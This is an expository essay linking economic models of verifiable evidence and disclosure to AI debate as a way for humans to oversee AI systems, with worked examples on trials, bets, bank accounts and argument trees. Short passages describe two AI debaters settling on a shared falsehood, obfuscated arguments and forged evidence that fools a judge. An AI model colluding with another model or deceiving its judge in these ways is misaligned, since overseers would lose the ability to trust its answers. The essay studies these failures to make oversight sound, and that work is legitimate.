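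Normal evidence removes the difficulty. The receiver can ask the first sender to back each claim θ′ with the maximal evidence for θ′, the one disclosure that proves everything she could prove in that state. If this disclosure is also possible in some other state θ, normality implies that E(θ) contains all of E(θ′). If the two sets differ, E(θ) also contains evidence that is unavailable in θ′, and the opponent can use it to refute θ′.

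So under normality the refutability condition reduces to requiring that no two states have the same evidence set. This is necessary even without normality, because if E(θ) and E(θ′) are the same, any backing for θ′ is also available in θ, and no disclosure possible in θ can refute θ′.

If there were time for two pieces, for example, the pianists' evidence would be normal. An agent who claimed Y would have to play both recordings, which is impossible in states X and Z. An agent who claimed X in state Y could support the claim with Q, but his opponent would answer with R.

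Lipman's trial shows that a receiver does not always need normality. With three or more possible figures, the defendant's lawyer could rule out every false one if he had time, but he can present only one proof, so his evidence is not normal. He can still refute any false figure that his opponent names, because she has to commit to a single figure and he needs to answer only that one.

### What happens without opposed interests

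The judge in the trial treats the second lawyer's failure to refute a figure as a reason to believe it. This makes sense only if that lawyer would have wanted to refute a false figure.

Suppose the defendant has insurance, so a large award costs him nothing, and the plaintiff has secretly promised him a share of it. The damages are $1 million, but the plaintiff's lawyer claims they are $3 million. The defendant's lawyer could prove her wrong but withholds the proof. The judge hears what honest lawyers would say if the damages really were $3 million, and so awards the full amount.

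Such a deal would be pointless if the defendant had to pay the award himself, because the extra $2 million would only move from him to the plaintiff. If an insurer outside the courtroom pays, the two can divide the $2 million. The judge therefore needs to know that the two sides want different decisions, and a heated argument doesn't prove that they do.

### What happens when a sender does not know the truth

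To refute a lie, an opponent must also know that it is a lie and which evidence would expose it. Suppose the defendant's lawyer finds the right proof only with probability q, and the judge goes on believing any figure the lawyer does not refute.

If the damages are $1 million and the plaintiff's lawyer claims $3 million, she gets $1 million when her opponent finds the proof, which happens with probability q, and $3 million when he does not. With q = 0.9, she gets $1.2 million on average. Lying raises her average award for any q below 1, because at worst she gets the $1 million she would have received for telling the truth. If the damages are $2 million, she can lose by lying, because she still gets only $1 million if her claim of $3 million is refuted. That claim gets her 3 − 2q million dollars on average, so she prefers the truth when q is above one half.

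The judge could restore her incentive with a fine for refuted claims. At q = 0.9 the fine would have to be at least about $222,000. The required fine grows quickly as the opponent becomes less reliable, and at q = 0.1 it is $18 million.

Doubt about what a seller knows stops unravelling halfway, and the same doubt applies here to the second sender's silence. A lawyer who offers no refutation may have found the figure to be correct, or may have failed to find an error in it. The judge in AI debate faces the same doubt when the software reviewer offers no refutation.

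The first sender's ignorance causes a different kind of harm. Suppose the damages are $2 million but the plaintiff's lawyer believes they are $3 million. Her opponent refutes that figure and claims $1 million, and the judge awards half of what the plaintiff should get. The rule leads to the truth when both senders know it, but when the first sender is mistaken, it lets the second decide the outcome, even though he has a stake in it and no reason to be honest.

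### What happens when disclosure is costly

Bull and Watson acknowledge that their analysis "leans heavily" on the assumption that presenting existing evidence costs nothing. In the trial, the defendant's lawyer will pay for a refutation only if it lowers the award by more than it costs.

Suppose the possible figures start at $1 million and rise in steps of $100,000, and a proof costs $150,000. If the damages are $1 million, the plaintiff's lawyer can safely claim $1.1 million, because refuting her would save her opponent at most $100,000, which is less than the proof would cost him. But if she claims $1.2 million, refuting her would save him $200,000, which is more than the proof costs, so he will refute her.

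In this example, the judge's error can never exceed the cost of the proof, because the opponent has enough reason to refute any false figure that exceeds the minimum by more than that cost. This fits Bull and Watson's view that a model with costless evidence is probably a good approximation when the cost is relatively small. But in the example with three figures, the defendant's lawyer would never present a proof that cost more than $2 million, so his opponent could always claim $3 million.

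### What to believe after a refutation

A refutation shows that one claim is false but usually leaves several possibilities open. Unless the receiver has a suitable conclusion ready for this case, the threat of refutation may not deter anyone.

Suppose the judge initially considers the three figures equally likely and, when one is refuted, averages the other two. The true damages are $1 million, and the plaintiff's lawyer says $2 million. If her opponent proves her wrong, the judge averages $1 million and $3 million and still awards $2 million, so the refutation doesn't change the award even though it is correct and everyone in court accepts it.

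A judge who knew what the plaintiff's lawyer wanted could solve this by responding to any refuted claim with the lowest award still possible. The rule in Lipman's trial achieves the same result without this knowledge because it lets the opposing lawyer choose the award, and he has an incentive to choose the one the plaintiff's lawyer would like least.

Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez (2014), in *Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication*, use a related idea in a more general setting, where players make public announcements, backed by evidence, before playing a game. They characterise the games that have a fully revealing equilibrium with what they call extremal beliefs, meaning that when a player departs from the expected announcement, the others attribute the departure to a single type of that player.

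A harsh conclusion deters lies, but it also punishes a lawyer who honestly believed that the damages were $3 million when they were $2 million. Averaging would have given her client $1.5 million instead of $1 million. However, averaging also lets a lawyer with a $1 million case claim $2 million without fear of refutation.

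## Which states the evidence must tell apart

The refutability condition lets a receiver identify the exact state, which is often more than he needs, because the evidence has to separate only states that call for different decisions. The classical venue, for example, pays a pianist whether or not she also plays blues, so it does not need evidence that separates the two cases.

### Measurability

Ben-Porath and Lipman state this as a condition on the receiver's outcome function f. The function is measurable if f(θ) = f(θ′) whenever every sender has the same evidence in θ as in θ′. So if a measurable f gives two states different outcomes, at least one sender must have evidence in one state that he lacks in the other.

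Suppose a seller can prove nothing when her product is level 1, "at least 2" when it is level 2 or 3, and both "at least 2" and "at least 4" when it is level 4. Her evidence is the same at levels 2 and 3. A buyer who wants to pay exactly what the product is worth must treat those two levels differently, so his outcome function is not measurable, though it would be if he only wanted to avoid level 1.

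Measurability is necessary whenever the senders' preferences over decisions are the same in every state, as with a seller who always wants a higher price. If their evidence is also the same in two states, they have the same options and preferences in both, so any behaviour that is an equilibrium in one is also an equilibrium in the other, whatever rules the receiver sets. If their preferences varied between states, the receiver could sometimes learn the state by offering the senders a choice and seeing which option they took.

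Measurability is also sufficient if at least two senders know the state and the receiver can impose large fines. Ben-Porath and Lipman illustrate this with an example that fits the rare coin. Take the finder who owes a museum half the coin's value and so would rather hide it, and add a colleague who knows whether the coin exists but cannot produce it. Suppose the museum's decision is worth at most $100 to either man, and the museum sets these rules:

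1. The finder claims Y or N. The museum's decision will follow this claim whatever happens later.
2. The colleague either accepts the claim, which ends the matter, or challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the finder pays $150, plus another $1 if he does not show the coin. The museum treats the coin as proof of Y and its absence as a sign of N. It pays the colleague $150 if this contradicts the finder's claim, and charges him $150 if it agrees.

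By the third step the decision is fixed and the finder has lost his $150, so he will show the coin if he has it, to save $1. The colleague can foresee this, so he challenges false claims and accepts true ones. A lie would cost the finder at least $150 and gain him at most $100. He therefore tells the truth at the start, and nobody pays anything.

The colleague contributes only the knowledge of when to challenge, not evidence. The rules still work if coins can be forged, provided that a fake coin costs more than the $1 it would save.

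The number of senders and the size of the payments both matter, as Ben-Porath and Lipman show with further theorems and counterexamples.

| Senders | Payments the receiver can impose | Is measurability sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any size | Not always |
| Two or more | Larger than any sender's stake in the decision | Yes, if they speak in turn |
| Two | Small | Not always |
| Three or more | Arbitrarily small | Yes, if the evidence is normal and they all speak at once |
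| Any number | None | Not always |

Their counterexample for two senders has the same structure as the coin. If each man values his preferred decision at $100 and the other decision at nothing, no set of rules works when all payments must stay below $50. A receiver dividing goods can sometimes do without money, because he can punish a sender by giving that sender's share to someone else.

### One truthful equilibrium or all of them

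Bull and Watson require only that at least one equilibrium produce the intended outcomes, while Ben-Porath and Lipman require every equilibrium to produce them, a condition economists call full implementation.

Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2024) point out in *Direct implementation with evidence* that the weaker requirement is trivial to meet in this setting. Their example is a government that will allow a building project, shrink it or scrap it, depending on whether the environmental damage would be low, medium or high. A construction firm always wants the project, an environmental group always wants it scrapped, and both know the true level of damage.

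If the government fined the firm and the group heavily whenever their reports differed, honest reporting would be an equilibrium, because neither would gain by being the only liar. But it would also be an equilibrium for both to report "low" in every state. The group would hate the result, but would have to pay the fine if it contradicted the firm.

Two AI systems trained under such a rule could settle on a shared falsehood as easily as on the truth, so a debate protocol should make the correct side win in every equilibrium, not just in one. Completeness and soundness, as Li and colleagues define them, ensure this. Completeness gives Alice a way to win with a true claim whatever Bob does, so she must win in every equilibrium, since otherwise she would switch to that strategy. Soundness likewise ensures that Bob wins in every equilibrium when the claim is false. Neither property guarantees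 that training will reach an equilibrium.

Eliminating the bad equilibria can require strange rules. For three or more senders and small payments, Ben-Porath and Lipman use a rule that if the reports conflict in too many ways, whoever names the largest whole number chooses the outcome. Such a conflict cannot be an equilibrium, because each loser would rather have named a larger number. Banerjee and colleagues object that a sender in such a contest may have no best reply, and they design rules that avoid this problem.

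### Sorting lies by the evidence against them

The rules depend on who could disprove each lie. In the building example, nobody can prove anything if the damage is low. If it is medium, the firm has a study proving that it is at least medium. If it is high, the firm and the group can both prove that it is high.

Suppose the true level is medium. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of lie:

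- **Other-refutable:** the group says "low", and the firm can disprove this with its study.
- **Self-refutable:** the firm says "low", and nobody but the firm has the study that disproves it.
- **Nonrefutable:** either of them says "high", and no evidence that exists at medium damage can rule this out.

The firm is tempted to lie by saying "low", while the group does not want to say "low" and is tempted to lie by saying "high". Neither side has evidence to refute the other's lie.

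The government asks both sides to report a level and present their evidence at the same time. It deters other-refutable lies by making the liar pay a fine to whoever refutes the lie. With two senders, the fine is five times the most either could gain from the decision.

The mechanism catches nonrefutable lies by checking for missing evidence. If the damage were high, both sides would hold proof of it, so the government fines anyone who says "high" when that proof does not appear. This works for every nonrefutable lie when the evidence is normal, because if no sender can refute a false state, each would have at least as much evidence in that state as in the true one, and some sender would have more.

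The firm's false "low" is harder to correct because the firm must supply the evidence against itself. Whenever a report lacks full support, the government charges each side a small amount that shrinks as that side's evidence becomes more precise. If the group truthfully reports "medium", the firm can reduce its charge by handing over the study. The government then fines the firm because the two reports disagree about what evidence the firm should have. It does not fine the firm for contradicting its own report, because it needs to get the study before it can correct anything.

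Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under these rules, measurability is necessary and sufficient for full implementation with two or more senders, provided that the senders' evidence is normal and the receiver can impose large enough fines. The senders can all speak at once, although speaking at once prevented the judge in Lipman's trial from learning the truth. In that trial, the defendant's lawyer could present only one of his possible proofs, and the judge could not impose fines. Banerjee and colleagues extend their result to evidence that is costly to present, as long as the receiver knows an upper limit on the cost.

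### Evidence monotonicity

Measurability depends only on which evidence exists. In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux (2011) propose a condition that also depends on what senders want and what their evidence costs. They study full implementation when everyone speaks at the same time, and they require that nobody bear an avoidable evidence cost in equilibrium.

An outcome function f is evidence-monotonic if the receiver can choose a least-cost disclosure for each sender in each state θ, together written e*(θ), that meets the following condition. Whenever f(θ) and f(θ′) differ, some sender has an alternative decision and disclosure that he would prefer, in θ′ but not in θ, to f(θ) and his part of e*(θ). Without such a sender, everyone who is content to act as if the state were θ when it is θ would also be content to do so when it is θ′, so the wrong decision, f(θ), would be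 an equilibrium in θ′.

Kartik and Tercieux prove that this condition is always necessary. It is also sufficient when there are three or more senders and, for every outcome, at least two of them would prefer a different one.

For hard evidence, the condition is the same as measurability if the evidence is normal, preferences do not depend on the state, and the receiver can always offer a sender something better. The last requirement matters because a sender who already gets his favourite decision has no reason to disprove the claim that led to it.

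The pianist example shows why normality matters. Suppose only one sender has recordings of the pianist and he may play just one, while the other senders know the state but can show nothing. In state Y, where she plays both styles, he must choose between the classical piece Q and the blues piece R. If he plays Q in equilibrium, all the senders could say and show the same things in state X. Nobody would gain by deviating in X, because every deviation available there is also available in Y, where it brings no gain. The decision in Y must therefore match the decision in X or, if he plays R, the decision in Z.

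Measurability would allow three different decisions here, since all three evidence sets differ. Ben-Porath and Lipman's result for senders who speak in turn shows that the receiver can achieve this with large fines. If the sender claims Y and another sender replies that the state is X, the first knows that he has to play R. (Kartik and Tercieux give a similar example with several experts who can each prove only one of two propositions, but two such experts could get round the limit by proving one each.)

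Evidence monotonicity can be much easier to satisfy than measurability when senders slightly dislike lying. Suppose they can report any state. The same reports are then available in every state, so only a constant outcome function is measurable. But every outcome function is evidence-monotonic, because a sender whose report doesn't affect the decision prefers to tell the truth. Even a very weak preference for honesty can therefore substitute for hard evidence, if the receiver can rely on it.

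### Evidence that stays hidden

Most of these results assume that every sender knows the state and that the receiver can commit to fines. Without those assumptions, senders may never present useful evidence, even when it exists. Hyun Song Shin showed in 1994 that full revelation is impossible when the receiver is uncertain about what evidence a sender has, which is why unravelling stopped halfway for the seller who might not know her product's quality.

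Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, ask whether a second sender helps. In their model the state is 0 or 1, and each sender may receive a signal about it. The signals are independent given the state. A sender with a signal can disclose it or pretend to have none, and each sender wants to push the receiver's estimate in a known direction.

If disclosure is free, each sender reveals what he would reveal alone, so the receiver gains a second source. If concealment is costly, perhaps because an auditor may discover it, each sender discloses more when the other does. But if disclosure is costly, each discloses less when the other discloses more, and the receiver may be better off with only one sender, even if the two have opposite interests.

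Their numerical example makes the two states equally likely and gives each sender an 80% chance of receiving a signal. The signal is conclusive 30% of the time, and an inconclusive signal points to the correct state with probability 0.7. Disclosure costs 0.36, on a scale where moving the receiver's estimate from 0 to 1 is worth 1.

Consider a sender who wants a high estimate and whose signal puts the probability of state 1 at 0.7. Disclosing the signal costs him 0.36. If he is the only sender, disclosure is worth 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34 to him and silence is worth 0.31, so he discloses. Now add an opponent who reveals every signal that favours the other side. If the first sender keeps quiet, the opponent may keep quiet too, which suggests to the receiver that the opponent has nothing good to show. The first sender now expects an average estimate of 0.38 if he stays silent, which is more than the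 0.34 he would get from disclosing, so he no longer discloses.

In the only equilibrium with both senders, each discloses only conclusive signals in his favour. The receiver's average squared error rises slightly, from 0.1864 with one sender to 0.19 with two, even though the added sender is a well-informed opponent of the first. If the disclosure cost is slightly higher, at 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which she does as well as with one sender.

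Kartik and colleagues also consider the case where disclosure is free and any sender who receives a signal receives the same one, though each may independently receive nothing. Two senders with the same interests then behave like one sender who is more likely to be informed, so they disclose more. Two with opposite interests each disclose less than they would alone, because when neither speaks, the receiver suspects both of hiding something, and the suspicions partly cancel out.

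The four-level example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the seller and a second person each have an independent 50% chance of knowing the quality, and each can either prove it exactly or say nothing.

| Who may speak | Price after silence | Levels they reveal if informed | Buyer's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | 2.17 | 3 and 4 | 0.85 |
| Two people who want a high price | 1.86 | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.55 |
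| One who wants a high price and one who wants a low price | 2.50 | 3 and 4 from the first, 1 and 2 from the second | 0.63 |

Here the buyer does better with a second person who shares the seller's interests than with an opponent. This advantage depends on the seller and the second person getting their information independently, since a second person who always knew exactly what the seller knew would add nothing. Only the opponent would ever prove that the quality is level 1.

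### Disclosure in the laboratory

These models assume that people draw the right inferences from what they see and from what others leave out. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) tested a case where the receiver can verify only part of what a sender tells her, using 540 students who played 30 rounds each.

In every round, the sender received two cards numbered from 1 to 9. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11, or at least 9 in some sessions. The sender reported both cards to the receiver, truthfully or not, and she accepted or rejected the hand. He earned a point if she accepted, and she earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. She saw neither card in one version of the game, and in the others she saw one, which either she or the sender chose.

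| Total needed for a good hand | No card shown | Receiver chooses the card | Sender chooses the card | Best equilibrium with one card shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The figures are the receiver's average points per round, which equal her share of correct decisions. One card helped her a lot, and who chose it made no significant difference.

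Receivers gained mainly from the cards themselves, and the evidence did not make senders much more honest. When a hand needed 11 to count as good, senders reported bad hands truthfully 12% of the time without evidence, 19% when the receiver chose the card and 20% when the sender chose it. These differences were not statistically significant.

When senders claimed to have a good hand and chose which card to reveal, they showed the higher card 96% of the time, and receivers judged whether it was high enough. When receivers chose the card, they checked the higher of the two claims only 65% of the time, as if carrying out random audits. They caught a false claim in 30% of these cases, and then nearly always rejected the hand.

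Other experiments suggest that people are worse at interpreting silence. Burdea and colleagues report that in tests of unravelling, senders conceal more than the theory predicts and receivers are not sceptical enough about the information senders withhold, although senders reveal more with repetition and feedback.

Burdea and colleagues also describe an experiment with several senders, which Stefan Penczynski and Sihong Zhang published in 2018. Buyers did not know how much evidence each seller had. They dealt either with a single seller or with one they chose after hearing from four. They were less sceptical when they could choose, perhaps because choosing gave them an illusion of control. However, the four sellers were competing for a customer, and none had the task of refuting the others' claims.

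## Argument trees and steps a judge can check

In AI debate, one side's job is to refute the other. None of the four sellers in that experiment had that job. The claims are also much longer than in the economic examples. A lawyer can refute a false damages figure with one proof. But a false result from a thousand-step calculation may come from one wrong step, and a judge with time to check only one step needs some way to find the wrong one.

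### Following one path

In Irving and colleagues' solution, Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one he disputes, and Alice splits that one in turn. They repeat this until they reach a statement the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting the prime numbers in a very large range. In a smaller example, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six.

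| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the claim above it, and that 15 is 3 × 5. Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, but whenever she splits a false count into two counts that add up to it, at least one of the two is false. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 20 rounds are enough for a million numbers.

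Irving and colleagues compare this single path to one game of Go, a board game in which the best first move depends on every possible continuation. A novice cannot work through all the continuations, but can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score.

### "There is" and "for all"

Complexity theorists sort problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They call a method polynomial-time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time program H that answers yes or no. Which problems H can settle depends on how many moves the debaters make before it answers.

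| Moves | Alice wins if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question as it stands | P |
| One | there is an x that H accepts | NP |
| Two | there is an x such that, for all y, H accepts | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | there is an x₀ such that, for all x₁, there is an x₂, and so on, such that H accepts | PSPACE |

One of their examples is choosing a holiday. Alice names a destination, Bob may name a better one, and the judge compares the two. Alice can be sure of winning only if she names a destination the judge likes at least as much as every alternative. Two moves are therefore enough to find the best of thousands of destinations, even if the judge could never go through the whole list.

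PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. The proof uses a known result that every such problem can be written in the form shown in the last row of the table. Alice makes the "there is" moves to show that the statement is true, and Bob makes the "for all" moves to show that it is false. Whoever is right has a good reply to anything the other does.

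The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge can also check any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* why this does not remove the need for a second debater. Shamir's result requires an explicit mathematical description of the whole computation. Human judgement is a black box, meaning one can ask it questions but cannot inspect how it reaches its answers. Irving and colleagues' theorem still holds when the computation consults a black box, but Shamir's does not.

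Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no method with a single system can work efficiently for every computation of this kind. With a single system, the judge has to check every human answer if the result depends on all of them being right. With an honest and well-informed opponent, the judge can check only the answer the opponent disputes. Lipman's trial is similar, since the judge learned almost nothing from one proof per trial until a second lawyer had committed to a figure. Chen and colleagues point out that using two systems requires assuming that they are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

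### Depth, width and halving

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an exact definition of the trees that debaters explore. A recursive decomposition has a width q, the number of subclaims at each split, and a depth d, the number of splits between the original claim and a leaf. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Each leaf is a question about some part of an underlying proof, and its correct answer is whatever human judgement says about that part.
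2. One fixed rule, M_D, computes the correct answer to any claim from the correct answers to its q subclaims.
3. At the top of the tree, the rule gives the correct answer to the original question.

The underlying proof can be up to q^d bits long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it implicit because the debaters never have to write it all out.

Their standard case is a record of a calculation with T steps. The top claim is that all T steps are right, and its subclaims are that the first half is right and that the second half is right. A claim at level k covers 2^k consecutive steps and is true when both of its subclaims are, so M_D is "and". After log₂ T splits, each claim covers one step. For T = 1,024, the tree has width 2, depth 10 and 1,024 leaves, and a debate reaches one leaf in ten rounds.

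*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes how to play this game. Alice gives the full state of the calculation at its midpoint, and Bob says which half contains an error. They then repeat this on that half.

For example, a bank account with 1,024 entries starts empty and ends with $80,000, but Alice claims it ends with $80,100 because she has counted a $200 deposit at entry 700 as $300. Bob asks for the balance after entry 512. Alice gives the right figure, so he disputes entries 513 to 1,024. Her balance after entry 768 is $100 too high, so he disputes entries 513 to 768. Each round halves the disputed range, and after ten rounds only entry 700 is left. The judge looks at the receipt for that entry and sees $200.

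Alice cannot hide the error by giving a false balance at a midpoint, because this only moves the error into the first half. Like the version number in the software example, the receipt is the only hard evidence, and the earlier rounds determine which receipt the judge looks at.

The method works well for the account because one number sums up all the earlier steps. In a general calculation, Alice has to state the full contents of memory at each midpoint, and the judge has to read about log₂ T such statements. Bob also has to redo the calculation to know which half is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore limit T to a polynomial number of steps, whereas the original theorem allowed exponentially many. With this limit, the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent whose computing power is unlimited.

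### Four requirements

To call a problem "decomposable" can mean any of four things, and a debate needs all of them:

- The claim has a tree, so that it splits into smaller claims and eventually into short ones.
- The judge answers the questions at the leaves correctly.
- The honest debater knows the right answer at every point in the tree.
- The subclaims at each split together entail the claim above them.

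Each of these can fail while the others hold. The examples below are illustrations, except where a source is named.

**A claim may have no argument tree.** Suppose the claim is that a 600-page novel is melancholy. Both debaters have read it and know that it is, and the judge can accurately describe any single page. But nobody has a rule for working out the mood of a book from the moods of its pages, since a cheerful page may be ironic. Splitting the book in half does not help either, because a reader's impression of the first 300 pages affects how she reads the rest, and she cannot write that impression down as she could a bank balance. The other requirements can still hold for claims that do split, such as the claim that the novel mentions rain on more than 100 pages.

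Irving and colleagues recognise this difficulty, noting that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody can formalise. They also note that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. Alice can summarise the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of her summary. This works perfectly if the parts simply add together, but they are unsure whether it works in general. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates debate to "factored cognition", the research organisation Ought's idea of a person dividing a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Both approaches assume that the task can be divided this way.

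**Leaves the judge gets wrong.** In the bank example, suppose Alice has a forged $300 receipt that fools the judge. Bob loses, even though the account still splits into entries, the entries still determine the total, and both debaters know the true balance. The formal guarantees do not cover this case, because the definition counts the human judgement at each leaf as correct. At best, they ensure that a debate reaches the conclusion the judge's answers support, even if some of those answers are wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when the judge answers some questions wrongly.

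A judge can answer a leaf correctly without understanding everything in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether one statement follows from three others. A judge with some mathematical training might be able to check the inference without knowing what the technical terms mean. They also ask whether a debater could exploit this with a statement that only looks logical.

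People may also disagree about a leaf. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras deal with this by having Alice predict the disagreement. In their example, she reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she thinks it is flawed. She estimates that a person would agree with probability three quarters. If Bob challenges her, several people judge the study, and she wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

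**Answers the honest debater does not know.** Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition provable if a single strategy available to the debaters correctly answers the original question, every subclaim and every leaf. The strategy may fail on a small share of questions. Their example of what can go wrong is a claim that a very large number is prime. Alice splits the claim into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. The tree is valid, and the judge can check any leaf with one division.

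If the number really is prime, a fast test will tell Alice so, and she then knows that every range is free of factors. But suppose it is the product of two huge primes. The same test tells Bob that her claim is false, but not what the factors are, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. He knows that one of her ranges contains a factor and cannot tell which. (AI researchers call an argument like Alice's obfuscated.)

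Most of the economic models have no counterpart to this requirement because they assume that a sender who knows the state θ also knows everything that follows from it. Under that assumption, Bob would know the number's factors as soon as he knew the number.

A debate can reach the wrong result if the subclaims do not entail the claim. Suppose Alice claims that a contract with 40 clauses is sound, and splits this into 40 subclaims, one for each clause. The judge can assess any clause correctly, the debaters know all the answers, and each clause is sound on its own. But clause 4 requires payment before delivery and clause 19 forbids it. Bob is right that the contract is unsound, yet he loses whichever subclaim he challenges, because all 40 are true.

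A better tree would also include a subclaim for each pair of clauses, which adds 780 subclaims. It would still miss a contradiction that appears only when three clauses apply together, and there are 9,880 sets of three.

Subclaims joined by "and" entail a claim if the claim is true in every state consistent with all of them. For example, a classical piece and a blues piece together prove that a pianist plays both styles, though neither piece proves it alone.

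Li and colleagues build this requirement into the rules. The rule that combines the answers may reject a proposed split, in which case the debater who proposed it loses at once. Every split the rule accepts must give the right answer to the claim whenever the answers to the subclaims are right, and people must be able to verify this easily. The rule may also reject valid splits that are hard to check. So a judge who looks at only one leaf is also relying on every split above it.

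Irving and colleagues describe a subtler failure in simulations that involve chance. Alice can choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. For example, no single toss is suspicious in a run of 1,024 coin tosses that all come up heads. Showing that each step could have happened therefore does not show that the outcome is typical.

### How much the judge has to read

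*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge can read, counting both the question and what the debaters write, and still decide correctly.

If the answer can depend on any of the n bits in the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ possible places to look, and these have to include all n bits of the question. A judge who can choose at random where to look, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

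They also prove an upper limit on the number of bits the judge needs to read for any problem that a circuit can solve. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads the name, which takes log₂ s bits for s gates, and then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take three more. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or 13 bits for a circuit with 1,024 gates.

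The debaters can also walk down through the circuit from its final output, taking turns to choose which input to follow, much as in the prime-counting example. The judge then reads every choice they make, which requires reading one bit more than the circuit's depth. This is a small number for a shallow circuit, but it can reach 1,025 bits if 1,024 gates form a single chain.

The main theorem extends the logarithmic limit to every problem that debate can decide efficiently. A judge who reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with added advice that depends only on the length of the question.

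Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge needs at least about 20 queries for a million-bit question when every bit matters. The upper limit they prove grows with the size of the circuit and reaches 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates. That is still very few, but it doesn't support their conclusion that about 20 queries are enough however complex the problem. The true number may be hard to establish, because proving that some problem in NP needs even log₂ n + 6 queries would show that it requires a circuit of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound they knew of was about 5n.

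These figures do not translate directly into human effort. Reading a bit takes almost no time, whereas answering one question of judgement, such as whether a study is flawed, might take an afternoon. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras count questions of judgement instead. They show that a fixed number of questions is enough, however long the calculation is, when people's answers are consistent.

Both results assume that Bob can find the error. Li and colleagues study the case where he can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees the whole tree and may question Alice freely. They prove that if every leaf contains a different question, the checker has to test at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d leaves, where ε is the chance of error the checker will accept. The factor ρ measures how easily errors in the subclaims can change the verdict on the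 claim above them. When "and" joins q true subclaims, a single error can change the verdict, and ρ equals q.

In the bank account example, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so ρ^d is 1,024, the total number of entries. If Bob knows the true balances, the judge needs to see one receipt. If he doesn't, he and the judge have to look at at least 820 of the 1,024 receipts to be right 90% of the time.

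## How an opponent's challenge can replace complete disclosure

In the bank example, the judge does not have to look at hundreds of receipts, because the opponent knows the true balances. Economists have found the same effect in examples small enough to check by hand. In these examples, nobody has time to present all the evidence, but the receiver still learns the truth because one side commits to a claim and the other then chooses which part of it to challenge.

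### A bet about a pianist

Bull and Watson add a second player to their three-state table. Their example is abstract, but it can be described as a bet. Player 2 owes player 1 $1 if the pianist plays only one style, and owes nothing if she plays both. Both players know what she can play, but only player 2 has recordings, and he must play exactly one of them to a referee. He can therefore play only the classical piece Q in state X, only the blues piece R in state Z, and either one in state Y. The referee wants him to pay in X and Z but not in Y.

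Suppose the mechanism is static, so the players name the state and player 2 plays his recording all at once. By the weak revelation result, the referee need only consider rules under which both players name the true state in equilibrium. Bull and Watson show that no such rules exist, for much the same reason as when both lawyers spoke at once in Lipman's trial:

1. In state Y, player 2 says "Y" and plays one of his recordings. Suppose it is Q.
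2. If player 1 lies in state Y by saying "X", the referee hears "X" from player 1, and "Y" together with Q from player 2. To deter this lie, the referee must not make player 2 pay.
3. In state X, player 1 honestly says "X". If player 2 lies by saying "Y" and plays Q, the referee hears exactly the same thing. To deter this lie, he must make player 2 pay.
4. He cannot do both. If player 2 plays R in state Y instead, the same conflict arises between Y and Z when player 1 says "Z".

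The referee can't deter both lies by splitting the dollar, because he would have to give player 1 nothing to deter the first and the whole dollar to deter the second. He could deter both by fining both players whenever they disagree, but that is impossible in a bet where one player's loss is the other's gain.

A dynamic mechanism solves the problem. Player 2 hears player 1's claim before choosing a recording. He owes nothing if player 1 says "Y" or if the recording contradicts the claim (R contradicts "X", and Q contradicts "Z"). Otherwise, he pays.

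In state Y, player 2 can refute either lie, since he has both recordings and now knows which one he needs. In state X he has only Q, which refutes a false "Z" but does not contradict an honest "X". State Z works the same way. Player 1 therefore does best to tell the truth.

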